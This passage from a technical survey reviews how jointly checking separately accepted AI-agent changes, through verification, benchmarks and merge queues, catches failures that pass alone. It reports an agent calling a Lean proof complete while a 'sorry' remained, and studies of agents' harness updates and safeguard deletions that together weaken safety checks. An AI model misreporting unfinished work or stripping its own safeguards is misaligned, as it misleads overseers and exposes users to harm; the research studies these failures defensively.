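Lin and colleagues' VERDICT comes closer to simultaneous work because many agents revise contracts at the same time, though the program code does not change. VERDICT uses Frama-C/WP, which tries to prove properties for executions of any length instead of searching up to a bound. When a proof fails, such tools typically do not give a concrete counterexample, so someone still has to find out whether the code or the contract is wrong.

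Only a function's own agent may edit its contract, so the callers' agents have to ask for changes. Earlier systems verified callees before callers, which left most agents waiting. In VERDICT, an agent whose callee has no contract yet reads the callee's code, guesses a contract and starts work immediately.

Agents correct wrong guesses with two kinds of message. An agent sends a *Supply* message to announce a new contract to the callers' agents, which triggers the rechecks described earlier. A caller's agent sends a *Demand* message to ask a callee's agent for a stronger postcondition or a weaker precondition. It must first show that the requested property would complete its own proof. The callee's agent accepts only if it can prove the property for the existing code. One message can trigger others in both directions, and the process ends when no messages are left or every agent has used up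 its allowed rounds.

With the new `pick` and `place`, the agent for `pick` might publish the range 0 to 15. A Supply message then reaches the agent for `place`, whose proof now fails. It demands the range 0 to 7, which the agent for `pick` cannot prove because the code returns 8 for x = 8. The agent for `place` might then require x to be at most 7, which moves the problem to its callers. If any of them can pass a larger number, a proof goal stays open, which shows that the two changes are incompatible. Lin and colleagues did not test such a case, but nothing in the protocol seems to rule it out.

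The final result is reliable for any group of functions whose agents have *converged*, meaning the agents have no messages waiting and no unproved obligations. If the functions at the top of the group receive inputs that satisfy their preconditions, all the properties in the group hold. A project could therefore accept one part of a program as proved while another part is still unresolved.

The evaluation covered 15 programs, most with fewer than 2,000 lines. The largest by far was a complete parser for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. It has 210 functions in about 20,000 lines, with call chains up to 16 levels deep. The table shows the results for VERDICT and two earlier systems that verify callees first, all using Claude Opus 4.5.

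| System | Runtime-error goals proved | Contract goals proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERDICT | 100% | 90.6% | 5.7 hours |
| PREGUSS | 58.3% | 59.6% | 70 hours |
| SpecSyn | 23.5% | 45.8% | 18 hours |

The parser in the first row is close to a full proof but does not have one yet, even though 100% of its runtime-error goals were proved. Those goals are statements such as "this address is valid", and their proofs may rely on contracts. Almost a tenth of the parser's contract goals, which include the preconditions that callers have to meet, remained unproved. Across all 15 programs, VERDICT proved 99.9% of the runtime-error goals and 94.5% of the contract goals.

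VERDICT is faster but more expensive because it makes more calls to the language model. On the full parser, it cost 2.7 times as much as PREGUSS with Opus 4.5 and 3.1 times as much with Sonnet 4.6. The cost ratio was higher on smaller programs.

On a part of the parser with 53 functions, running up to 32 agents at once cut the time from 150 minutes to 21, a speedup of about 7. The first round of work alone was 19 times as fast as the sequential run, but agents then spent time correcting contracts that others had guessed wrongly. A program with only three levels of calls lost much less of its initial speedup. A batch of changes that touches many levels of one call chain will probably need more correction than a batch of unrelated changes.

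Lin and colleagues also switched off Demand messages, so agents could still learn that a callee's contract had changed but couldn't ask for a better one. On two parts of the parser with deep call chains, the share of contract goals proved fell from 99.7% to 81% with Opus 4.5 and to 84% with Sonnet 4.6. When the researchers instead stopped agents from guessing contracts, the share stayed above 99%, but the number of demands rose from 28 to 49 with Opus 4.5 and from 11 to 48 with Sonnet 4.6. On four programs with shorter call chains, neither change made much difference.

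These figures support the idea that contracts need to be passed in both directions when many functions are being revised. They do not show how often two changes to *code* would conflict, or whether the agents would reliably recognise an impossible demand. VERDICT also cannot yet handle programs that rely on linked lists or trees, where one agent's change can affect memory that another function reaches through a long chain of pointers.

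### Parallel proofs of whole systems

Two recent projects had agents write proofs for large systems, and both rely on contracts to combine the agents' work. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), many Claude Code agents work in parallel to verify xv6, a small operating system. Each has its own copy of the repository, where it edits specifications and proofs, runs the proof checker Rocq and resolves merge conflicts. A job on the shared repository continuously checks that all the proofs are still valid.

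The project's main theorem connects the specifications of the individual functions. If two parts of the operating system rely on incompatible specifications, Rocq rejects the proof of that theorem, even if each function meets its own specification. The project therefore routinely checks its functions jointly, although it does so by combining contracts and proofs instead of putting all the code into one formula. An agent that changes a specification can't prove the theorem until the rest of the project is consistent with the change.

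*SafeJIT* (2026) describes a similar division of labour for a compiler that produces machine code while a program runs. The proof of each function relies only on the specifications of the functions it calls, so different agents can work on different functions in any order. The work took 29 days, and the proof is about 75 times the size of the code. At one point an agent reported a result as proved although it still contained a `sorry`, the proof checker Lean's marker for a missing proof. The agent noticed and fixed this in its next step.

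Both projects are vulnerable to mistakes in the assumptions that all the proofs share. The two bugs discussed in *SafeJIT* were in the model of the running process, which the proof-writing agent had written itself. The proof of each function, and the combined proof, can be correct relative to such a model while the real program behaves differently. A joint check of a batch has the same weakness if all the functions rely on the same wrong model of the hardware, the operating system or an outside library.

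## Experiments that combine separately accepted agent changes

When agents write proofs, a proof checker rejects specifications that do not fit together. Most changes by agents never get such a check. Researchers who have combined agents' changes judged the result with tests, replays of earlier tasks or a benchmark's own safety rules, not with bounded model checking (BMC). Many of the changes they combined were whole patches, and some were instructions to an agent rather than code.

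A failure in such an experiment is as good as a counterexample, because it comes from actually running the combination. As with any test, a pass is weaker evidence than a pass in BMC, and if the system includes a language model, a second run on the same input may give a different result. The main lesson for verification is to count only new failures. The rates don't carry over, because most of the researchers chose cases in which interactions were likely.

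### Pairs of agents on one library

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave two agents different features to add to the same version of an open-source library. They wrote 199 features for 12 libraries and formed 652 pairs of features that touch overlapping code. The reference solutions conflict textually in 77.3% of the pairs, but every pair is compatible, because the researchers also wrote a joint solution for each that passes all the tests. The agents work in separate containers and can send each other messages. The benchmark then merges their patches and runs the tests for both features.

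Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on roughly a quarter of the tasks, while a single agent that built both features succeeded on nearly half. Exchanging messages helped the paired agents avoid editing the same lines. For GPT-5, messages raised the share of tasks in which an ordinary git merge passed all tests from 13.9% to 20.4%. But when the ordinary merge fails, the benchmark tries keeping both agents' lines, and then uses a small model to resolve conflicts. After these steps, 27.9% of tasks passed, with or without messages.

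In one failed pair, the first agent replaced the function `edit_file` with `edit_files`, which handles several files. The second agent, working from the old version, wrote code that puts one file name into a shell command. In the merged program, that code received a list, and the command failed because no file had the list as its name. The second agent's code had an unwritten precondition that it would receive one file name, and the first agent's change violated it.

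The benchmark does not test each patch alone, so its failures include features that an agent got wrong and unresolved text conflicts. A smaller trial with 46 tasks has the same problem. Its success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected if each agent adds a feature that has to work, but the rate fell further than it would have if features failed independently, which would give about 57% with three agents and 47% with four.

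Later systems do much better on this benchmark. After removing broken pairs, *Relic* (2026) reports that its two-agent setup succeeded on 371 of 469 pairs (79.1%), against 277 (59.1%) for the best earlier setup with two equal agents. On 47 pairs where every setup used Claude Opus 4.6, one agent alone solved 26, the benchmark's original two-agent setup solved 13, and *Relic*'s solved 28. Splitting work between two agents can therefore halve the success rate or leave it about the same, depending on how they coordinate.

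### The same patches, alone and together

Xia and colleagues tested the same patches alone and merged, but at first they made an easy mistake. They ran each patch alone on only its own task's tests, and the merged program on both tasks' tests. If patch B alone broke one of task A's tests, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like an interaction. Once they ran all the tests in every case and discarded the agents' edits to test files, all but one of the apparent interactions disappeared, across 834 runs on 417 pairs of Django tasks.

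A verifier can produce the same false result. If researchers compared the empty pass of `pick` with a failure of the merged program, they might blame the combination even when agent A clamps to 0..31, which is already unsafe with the old `place`. The isolated check has to cover the same safety properties as the joint one.

The choice of tasks probably explains most of the low number. The tasks came from pull requests that people had reviewed, made compatible and merged into Django, and Xia and colleagues kept only pairs whose original patches merged without a text conflict. They then built harder cases from 12 real Django helper functions. A script renamed the helper, added a required argument or changed its return type, while GPT-5.5 wrote code that called the old version. New failures appeared in 105 of 108 runs. A short, accurate description of the other change prevented them in 89 of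 108 runs. In C or Rust, the build would reject calls to the renamed helper and calls without the new argument, so those failures would never reach a bounded model checker, but a changed return value of the same type, as in `pick`, would.

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) avoids text conflicts by having up to five agents write into one shared document, whose data structure combines simultaneous edits in the same order for every agent. No merge failed in 600 runs, but the data structure guarantees that, and half of the runs were sequential. The code could still contain semantic conflicts, such as duplicate declarations or mismatched types. Pugachev inspected 60 runs by hand and reports a semantic conflict rate of 5–10%, but in the same passage also reports rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones. No mixture of those two rates averages 5–10%, so we can conclude that such conflicts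 occurred, but not how often.

However, the parallel runs produced fewer TypeScript errors per 1,000 characters than the sequential runs on five of the six tasks, all of which were small web interfaces. The agents saw each other's edits while they worked, so there was no separately accepted version of each change to compare with the combined result.

### Whole queues of pull requests

A project with many open pull requests has to choose which to accept and in what order. Its history can't show which choice would have been best, because maintainers tried only some of the combinations. *BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 581 new pull requests, written for snapshots of 18 real repositories and arranged in queues of 32 or 33. Older pull requests and experts' suggestions guided the designs. Every pull request in a queue applies cleanly to the same starting version, but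 some are unsafe together, some depend on others, and some work only if the project accepts a whole group.

To confirm these relations, Xiong and colleagues ran every non-empty subset of each group of related changes and rejected the whole queue if any result differed from their prediction. The repository's public tests miss between 12% and 42% of the relations in a queue. For each missed relation, a hidden test fails on the unsafe combination but passes on the starting version and on control combinations.

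Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, worked through each queue three times. They could read up to 32 pull requests at once, run the public tests and postpone a few decisions. The agent merged the largest safe set without any failed attempts in only 8 of the 324 runs. It merged something unsafe in 226 runs, about 70%, and merged nothing in 59.

Three simple programs without a language model didn't handle any of the 18 queues exactly either. They try each pull request on top of those already accepted and keep it if the public tests pass. These tests run on the combined program, but like BMC without the right assertions, they don't check the property that the combination breaks.

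The models also listed the relations they noticed. These lists covered between 35% and 58% of the relations, weighted by importance, and the models almost always respected the relations they had listed. When Xiong and colleagues supplied the correct relations, the models' scores on related groups rose by 22 to 50 percentage points. Finding the relations seems to be a large part of the difficulty, although this comparison doesn't separate that from the difficulty of choosing and ordering the changes.

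### Updates to an agent's prompts, memory and tools

An agent's behaviour depends on its *harness*, which consists of the prompts, memory, skills and tools around the language model. Some agents update their harness from experience. Zhang and colleagues tested whether two updates to different parts can each be safe and still cause harm together. They ran the same request with neither update, with each one alone and with both. A pair was *eligible* only if the original harness was safe and each update, applied alone, kept the agent safe and able to do its task. They counted a failure only if the violation appeared with both updates but in none of the other runs, and the tool calls and their effects confirmed it.

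They explain the mechanism with an invented case rather than a logged run. A rule gives everyone in an authorised group access to the listed bank accounts. One update changes the prompt and adds Bob to the group. The other changes the memory and adds an account called BoA to the list. Bob can access BoA only when both updates are applied, because each supplies one of the two conditions, much as the wider clamp and the doubled index did. This access follows the rule, so it is a violation only if another requirement, which neither update mentions, bars Bob from that account.

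Zhang and colleagues found 43 failures of this kind: 22 among 157 eligible pairs in AgentDojo's simulated bank, 2 among 11 in Agent-SafetyBench, and 19 among 1,243 in Agent Security Bench, which has agents for ten professions. The 18 failures that needed three updates, like the three raised limits in `f`, `g` and `h`, consisted of 15 among 138 eligible triples in AgentDojo and 3 among 578 in Agent Security Bench.

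Existing methods generated the updates from ordinary tasks, without an attacker, which makes the failures more convincing. But the AgentDojo sample is narrow. It has 60 variants of one task, a refund calculation, and every pair combines the same tool update with one of ten others. All 22 failures therefore involve that tool update and are not independent discoveries.

The same experiments compared four ways of preventing the failures:

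| Method | Failures left (of 43) | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|
| safety check before every action | 1 | 81–140 seconds |
| re-evaluation of the whole harness after an update (SHE) | 12 | 77–138 seconds |
| tests of selected updates (HarnessLens) | 14 | 17–34 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues' monitor | 3 | 20–33 seconds |

The monitor keeps a record of which parts of the harness might interact. When an update arrives, it searches for new combinations among parts at most three links away in that record, and a small language model removes the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor runs a safety check only when all parts of a recorded combination are in use for the same action. This happened for 20% to 34% of actions.

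Re-evaluating the whole harness is the closest of the four to a joint check, but it left 12 failures, probably because it covers only the interactions that its validation tasks happen to trigger. BMC does not have this weakness within its bound. The monitor can miss any combination that is not in its record, as a joint check can if it leaves out a function. The monitor also acts while the program runs, unlike a joint check. It prevents the harmful step, as the guarded version of `place` does, but does not resolve the conflict between the changes.

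### Changes that arrive one after another

Two other studies concern sequential rather than simultaneous changes. In both, a gate tests each change on top of all the changes it has already accepted, as a merge queue does.

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let agents write new rules for themselves after a failure. Where possible, a gate then replays up to three sessions with that kind of failure and up to two "protected" sessions, in which some scores had been good. The gate accepts the rule if, on a scale from 0 to 1, the target score rises by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and no score in any replayed session falls by 0.05 or more.

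In 16 runs with four models on three families of benchmarks, the gate rejected 383 rules and accepted 420 based on replays. Of the rejected rules, 211 (55%) improved the failure they were written for but made protected behaviour worse. A gate that checked only the original failure would have accepted all 211. Replays therefore detected side effects in about a quarter of all the rules they decided.

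That share could be too low, because each replay included at most two protected sessions and the gate must have missed some side effects. It could also be too high, because an agent can score differently when it repeats the same session. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict.

Accepted rules could also do harm as they accumulated. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, the agent began 0.017 points ahead of an agent without the rules and ended 0.016 points behind, while the number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule had passed the gate. Tayebati and colleagues tracked five combinations of model and benchmark over time, and this was the only one with a statistically clear decline; three of the others improved. Contradictions between rules could explain the decline, but so could the amount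 of text, in which case no particular set of rules caused it. A second safeguard reran stored failures with all active rules, but it could not have detected a small loss spread over many other tasks.

*Masked Erosion* (So, Liu and Long, 2026) studied deletions instead. In its main environment, an agent's notes contain login details that belong to several people. Four written safeguards protect them: a label with each login's owner, a comparison with the user's own login, a check of the account after logging in, and a general rule never to act for someone else. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either the label or the comparison is enough on its own. The researchers measured the harm for all 16 subsets of the safeguards. They then ran 411 improvement loops in this environment and a second one. In 393 of these loops, each round proposed deleting one safeguard chosen at random. The gate usually compared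 the old and new versions on 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

A safeguard deletion is *masked* if the remaining safeguards still block the harm. Masked deletions caused new harm in only 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that left the agent unprotected. At a 1.6% rate, a test with four trap tasks would detect new harm only about 6% of the time. A gate that accepted every version that solved more tasks left five of six harnesses unprotected. When the gate required a statistically significant improvement, all six stayed protected, mainly because it accepted very few changes of any kind.

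The stricter gate failed in the second environment, where some safeguards made the tasks harder to complete. Deleting one of these safeguards produced a real gain in the success rate, and a larger test made the gate more likely to detect it. When each safeguard lowered the success rate by the same amount, all six harnesses tested on 20 tasks at a time stayed protected, while all six tested on 40 lost their protection.

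Testing directly for harm, with 120 extra runs per version, kept the login harnesses safe for the original model. But these harnesses had fewer spare safeguards. When So and colleagues reused them with a weaker model, it misused logins in 21% of runs, compared with 0.4% for harnesses from the gate that required a significant improvement. The results show how this failure can happen but not how often it does, because the researchers planted nearly all the deletions. The main claims rest on 14 tests that the researchers fixed in advance, and seven of them came out as predicted.

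The two length tests in the packet parser are redundant in the same way. If two agents removed them one after the other, a check of the second deletion on the current main branch would fail. If the agents removed them simultaneously, the test left in each agent's copy would mask the deletion, and BMC would pass both copies.

One remedy from So and colleagues could expose this before the merge. Their gate accepts a deletion only if the harness would remain protected after losing any one of the remaining safeguards. For the parser, a tool would take the first agent's copy, remove the remaining length test and run BMC again. The check would fail, showing that the agent had removed the last spare test. The gate also rejects single deletions that would have been harmless. In the login environment it did not reduce the number of solved tasks, but in the second environment it lowered the success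 rate by 35 percentage points.

### What each rate counts

| Experiment | Result | Counted among | How the researchers chose the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues, real tasks | 1 of 834 with a new failure | runs with a pair of patches | merged Django pull requests |
| Xia and colleagues, built tasks | 105 of 108 with a new failure | runs with a pair of patches | scripted changes to a function that the other patch must call |
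| Khatua and colleagues | about three quarters unsuccessful | all pairs, including text conflicts and faulty features | features written to overlap |
| Pugachev | 5–10% with semantic conflicts | unclear | 60 inspected runs on six small tasks |
| Xiong and colleagues | 226 of 324 with an unsafe merge | runs through a whole queue | pull requests written to interact |
| Zhang and colleagues | 43 of 1,411 unsafe together | pairs of updates that were each safe alone | updates generated from benchmark tasks |
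| Tayebati and colleagues | 211 of 383 with a side effect | rules rejected after replay | rules written after a failure |
| So and colleagues | 5 of 6 left unprotected | loops with the most permissive gate | planted deletions |

The share of queues that contain an unsafe pair can be much higher than the share of pairs that are unsafe, even for the same changes. A queue of 32 pull requests contains 496 pairs. If each pair independently had a 0.24% chance of being unsafe, about 70% of such queues would contain at least one unsafe pair.

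The rule for excluding cases also changes how the benchmarks rank. Among Zhang and colleagues' eligible pairs, Agent-SafetyBench has the highest failure rate of the three benchmarks, at 18%, compared with 14% for AgentDojo and 1.5% for Agent Security Bench. But only 11 of Agent-SafetyBench's 182 pairs were eligible. As a share of all the pairs they ran, its failure rate is the lowest, at 1.1%, compared with 3.7% for AgentDojo and 1.4% for Agent Security Bench.

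## Evidence from real repositories and merge queues

Most of these experiments used changes that researchers wrote or selected because they might interact. Public repositories show how often agents' changes overlap in ordinary use, but the largest studies count text conflicts, the first of the three levels, rather than broken safety properties.

### How often agents' pull requests conflict as text

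The largest count comes from Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*. They started with 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents and kept the 142,652 that were still open or had been closed without merging. For each one, a script fetched the last commit and the target branch. If the pull request was closed, the script used the branch as it stood at closing. It then ran an ordinary `git merge` without saving the result and recorded whether git stopped at a conflict. This worked for 107,026 pull requests, of which 27.67% conflicted. The others depended on commits or repositories that were no longer available.

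These conflicts are between an agent's pull request and its target branch, so a human may have made the other edit. The sample also leaves out merged pull requests, because git does not record conflicts that somebody resolved before the merge. The share of all agents' pull requests that end in conflict is probably much lower than the rate in the sample, since merged pull requests have no conflict left when they go in. The rate also increased with size, from about 10% for pull requests that changed around two lines to nearly 30% for those that changed around 25, but rose little after that.

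Xu and colleagues compared pull requests with each other, which is closer to checking a batch. They counted two pull requests as overlapping if both were open at the same time. A pull request that nobody had merged or closed counted as open until the end of the data, so an abandoned one overlapped with every later one. By this definition, 79.4% of the 33,596 pull requests overlapped with at least one other. In 99.5% of the 580,913 overlapping pairs, both came from the same product.

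Ten repositories account for 91.4% of these pairs. To keep them from dominating the results, Xu and colleagues tested only one pair per repository. For each pair, they fetched the last commit of each pull request and tried to merge the two with git. Conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs from the same product (19.8%) and 48 of 115 pairs from different products (41.7%). In about 42% of the conflicts that git reported, either one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted, or both had created a file with the same name.

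Differences between repositories may explain more of the gap between the two rates than differences between products. In a follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, the same three researchers compared the 60 repositories that had both a testable same-product pair and a testable mixed pair. They found conflicts in 17 same-product pairs and 26 mixed pairs, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

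Neither rate applies to a randomly chosen pair, because each repository counts only once. The follow-up also compared the files edited in 577,045 overlapping pairs, and only 7.4% of the pairs shared a file. Two agents' own edits rarely conflict as text unless they touch the same file, so text conflicts must be much rarer across all pairs than in the sample.

### Which pairs to check first

The main analysis in the follow-up study reused 715 of the first study's pairs. Git confirmed 167 text conflicts among them, and in 79 of these the two agents had edited no file in common. Nobody built or tested the merged programs.

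Two agents' branches can conflict even when the agents edited different files, if they started from different versions. Suppose agent A starts from Monday's main branch and edits `pick.c`. On Wednesday, somebody else changes `pick.c` on main. Agent B starts from Friday's main branch and edits `place.c`. Agent B's pull request lists only `place.c`, but its branch also contains Wednesday's edit. Git compares both branches with Monday's version when it merges them, so agent A's edit conflicts with Wednesday's. The researchers tried to apply only the agents' own edits to the common ancestor. This worked for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. At least 29% of the 167 conflicts were therefore not between the two agents' own edits.

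The same information helps decide which pairs to check first. For each pair, the researchers computed 12 facts that are available before the merge, such as the number of shared files, the age of each branch, and whether one branch's history touches a file that only the other agent edited. They trained a statistical model on these facts for 218 pairs, then used it to rank 497 pairs from other repositories by how likely they were to conflict. The top third of the ranking contained 81% of the 117 conflicts, compared with 83% for a more flexible model. Ranking pairs simply by whether their two histories touch a common file worked almost as well.

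Such a ranking is hardly needed for text conflicts. The median check took 0.02 seconds, so the study recommends checking every pair. Ranking would be more useful for bounded model checking, but this ranking predicts text conflicts, and a pair with a text conflict has no merged program to check until somebody resolves it. Pairs such as `pick` and `place` merge cleanly, so a ranking for joint checks would have to learn from known violations in clean merges.

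The researchers also simulated delaying work to avoid overlaps. Handling pull requests one at a time removed every overlap in edited files, but the median repository took 167% longer to finish. Delaying only the pull requests that a model predicted would overlap removed a median of 92% of the overlaps and took 65% longer.

### Why text conflicts do not measure violations

Xu and colleagues describe their conflict rate as a lower bound. That is reasonable for all the problems that uncoordinated changes cause, since these also include build failures and wrong behaviour. It is not a lower bound on inter-agent violations, because a text conflict can be harmless. If two agents each add a new function at the end of the same file, git reports a conflict, but keeping both functions resolves it.

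The follow-up study compared 1,469 pieces of conflicting text with the code that developers kept. In 76% of them, the result was exactly one agent's version or both versions together. Even these simple resolutions need a new check, because keeping one version can discard something the other agent's code needs.

Changes to different lines or files can merge cleanly and still fail together, so the text-conflict rate is not an upper bound on the rate of violations either. If 20 of 100 pairs conflict as text, there could be no violations at all, or one in each of the 80 clean merges. Xia and colleagues found almost as wide a range in clean merges, from hardly any new failures in reviewed changes to failures in nearly every run on changes built to interact.

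### Merge queues as joint checks

Many projects already check changes jointly, usually by running tests. A *merge queue* tests each change together with those ahead of it before any of them reach the main branch. According to GitHub's *Managing a merge queue*, a pull request must first pass its own checks. The queue then creates a temporary branch that contains the latest main branch, the pull requests ahead and the new one, and runs the required checks on it. If two pull requests are waiting, one run tests the first alone and another tests both. If the first fails, the queue removes it and retests the second without it.

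Suppose agent A's `pick` is first in the queue and agent B's `place` is second. The first run passes, because the new `pick` is safe with the old `place`. The second run contains both changes, and its result depends on the tests:

| Test in the second run | Result |
|---|---|
| `place(5)`, then cell 10 must contain 1 | passes |
| `pick(12)` must return 12 | passes |
| `place(8)`, then cell 14 must contain 1 | fails, because the program writes to cell 16 |
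| `place(8)`, without looking at the array | may pass, because C does not check array bounds |

For inputs up to 7, the merged program behaves the same as agent B's copy, so a test can reveal the fault only if it calls `place` with 8 or more and checks that the write went to the right cell. A bounded model checker run as one of the queue's required checks would find the fault without such a test.

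The queue's rules also affect pairs of changes that are safe together but include one that is unsafe alone, such as the clamp to 0..31 and the halved index. If the project's tests cover `place(16)`, the clamp fails its own checks without the halved index, so GitHub's queue will not admit the clamp until the halved index is in the main branch. Atlassian's *Manage pull requests with merge queues* describes a Bitbucket setting that requires a successful build only on the combined code. With that setting, the clamp can enter the queue behind the halved index and pass there.

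Large projects cannot wait for each test run to finish before starting the next. At BMW, a run takes about an hour, so testing one change at a time would allow 24 merges a day, but about 400 changes arrive daily. Jungwirth, Gruber and Fraser (2025) explain in *Improving Merge Pipeline Throughput in Continuous Integration via Pull Request Prioritization* that BMW tests 7 to 25 changes at once in each queue, assuming for each change that those ahead of it will pass. If one fails, the runs behind it start again. The queue halves the number of simultaneous tests after a failure and raises it by one after each successful merge.

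*CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Uber's queue also prepares for failures by testing a change both with and without the changes ahead of it. If the result is the same either way, the change may overtake a slower one. With a suitable test, agent B's `place` would pass without agent A's `pick` and fail with it, so it would have to wait. Comparing the two results identifies the inter-agent violation. Covering every possibility for three changes takes seven runs, so the system predicts which runs it will need. It also uses the dependencies between parts of the build to find changes that it can test independently.

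### Failures that appear in the queue

Merge queues can also provide evidence of how often changes that pass alone fail in combination. Over 15 business days in 2025, 506 of 7,727 test results in BMW's queues (6.5%) were failures, although the changes had already passed their own checks. Some of these failures may not come from interactions between changes. BMW's earlier checks run a selection of fast tests, so the queue may have run some tests for the first time, and other tests may be unreliable.

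Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues (2019) used a stricter definition at Uber in *Keeping Master Green at Scale*. They counted a "real conflict" only if the earlier changes worked together, the last change worked alone, and all of them together broke the build or its tests. The probability of a real conflict was about 5% for two simultaneous changes to the same part of the code and about 40% for sixteen. This is somewhat lower than the 54% expected if the last change had an independent 5% chance of conflicting with each of the other fifteen.

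Of these figures, this is the closest to a natural rate of inter-agent violations, but it comes from human developers, includes compilation errors, and covers only what the tests could detect. At Uber, hundreds of changes that had each passed their tests were once merged within minutes and together made the app much slower. Engineers spent hours bisecting the history to find the changes responsible.

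A merge queue protects the main branch only if it runs the relevant checks on the combined code. Bernstein's *Merge queue runbook*, the operating notes of a software project, describes two changes that passed separately but failed once combined. The project now tests such combinations in a queue, but it normally runs its macOS tests there only if a change looks relevant to macOS, and runs the full set after the merge. A violation that appears only on macOS could therefore reach the main branch before a test catches it.

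The queue itself can also be faulty. GitHub (2026) reports that on 23 April, its merge queue produced incorrect commits when it merged several pull requests as a group with one particular method. Later merges silently reverted earlier ones, affecting 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. As with the halved index, such a revert can make a safe program unsafe, so a project should also confirm that the code in the main branch is the code it checked.

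### Safety properties checked again at every release

A project can also keep a fixed list of safety properties and check them again whenever the program changes. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, did this for Antahkarana, an open system that runs AI agents and controls their actions. Its central property is that no action takes effect without a single-use permission token for that action. Before adding a feature, Soni writes a set of tests for it, called a gate. Each release must pass the new gates and all the earlier ones. A checker also searches a small model of the control logic, with 291 reachable states, for ways to break the central property. Over six further releases, the test suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and the property held in each release.

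Soni also gives the checker deliberately broken models that it must reject. In one, an action can take effect without a token, and the checker finds a violation in four steps. This guards against checks that pass vacuously, like the one for agent A's `pick`. A project could keep the unsafe combination of `pick` and `place` as a test case that its joint check must reject.

The repeated passes are weaker evidence about new code, because the checker examines a model of the control logic, not the program itself. If a release changes the program but not the model, the check will pass again, just as agent B's check keeps passing while it contains the old `pick`. To test whether the program matches the model, Soni replays recorded runs of the program through the model and fails the release if the model disallows any of them. This can reveal a mismatch only if it occurs in a recorded run.

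One system can show that this routine is practical over several releases, but not how often it would miss a violation. Even if each release independently had a 39% chance of breaking the property, there would be about a 5% chance that six releases in a row left it intact. Soni also acknowledges that the results come from the project's own tests. Because the releases were sequential, they do not show how well the gates would handle simultaneous changes by different agents.
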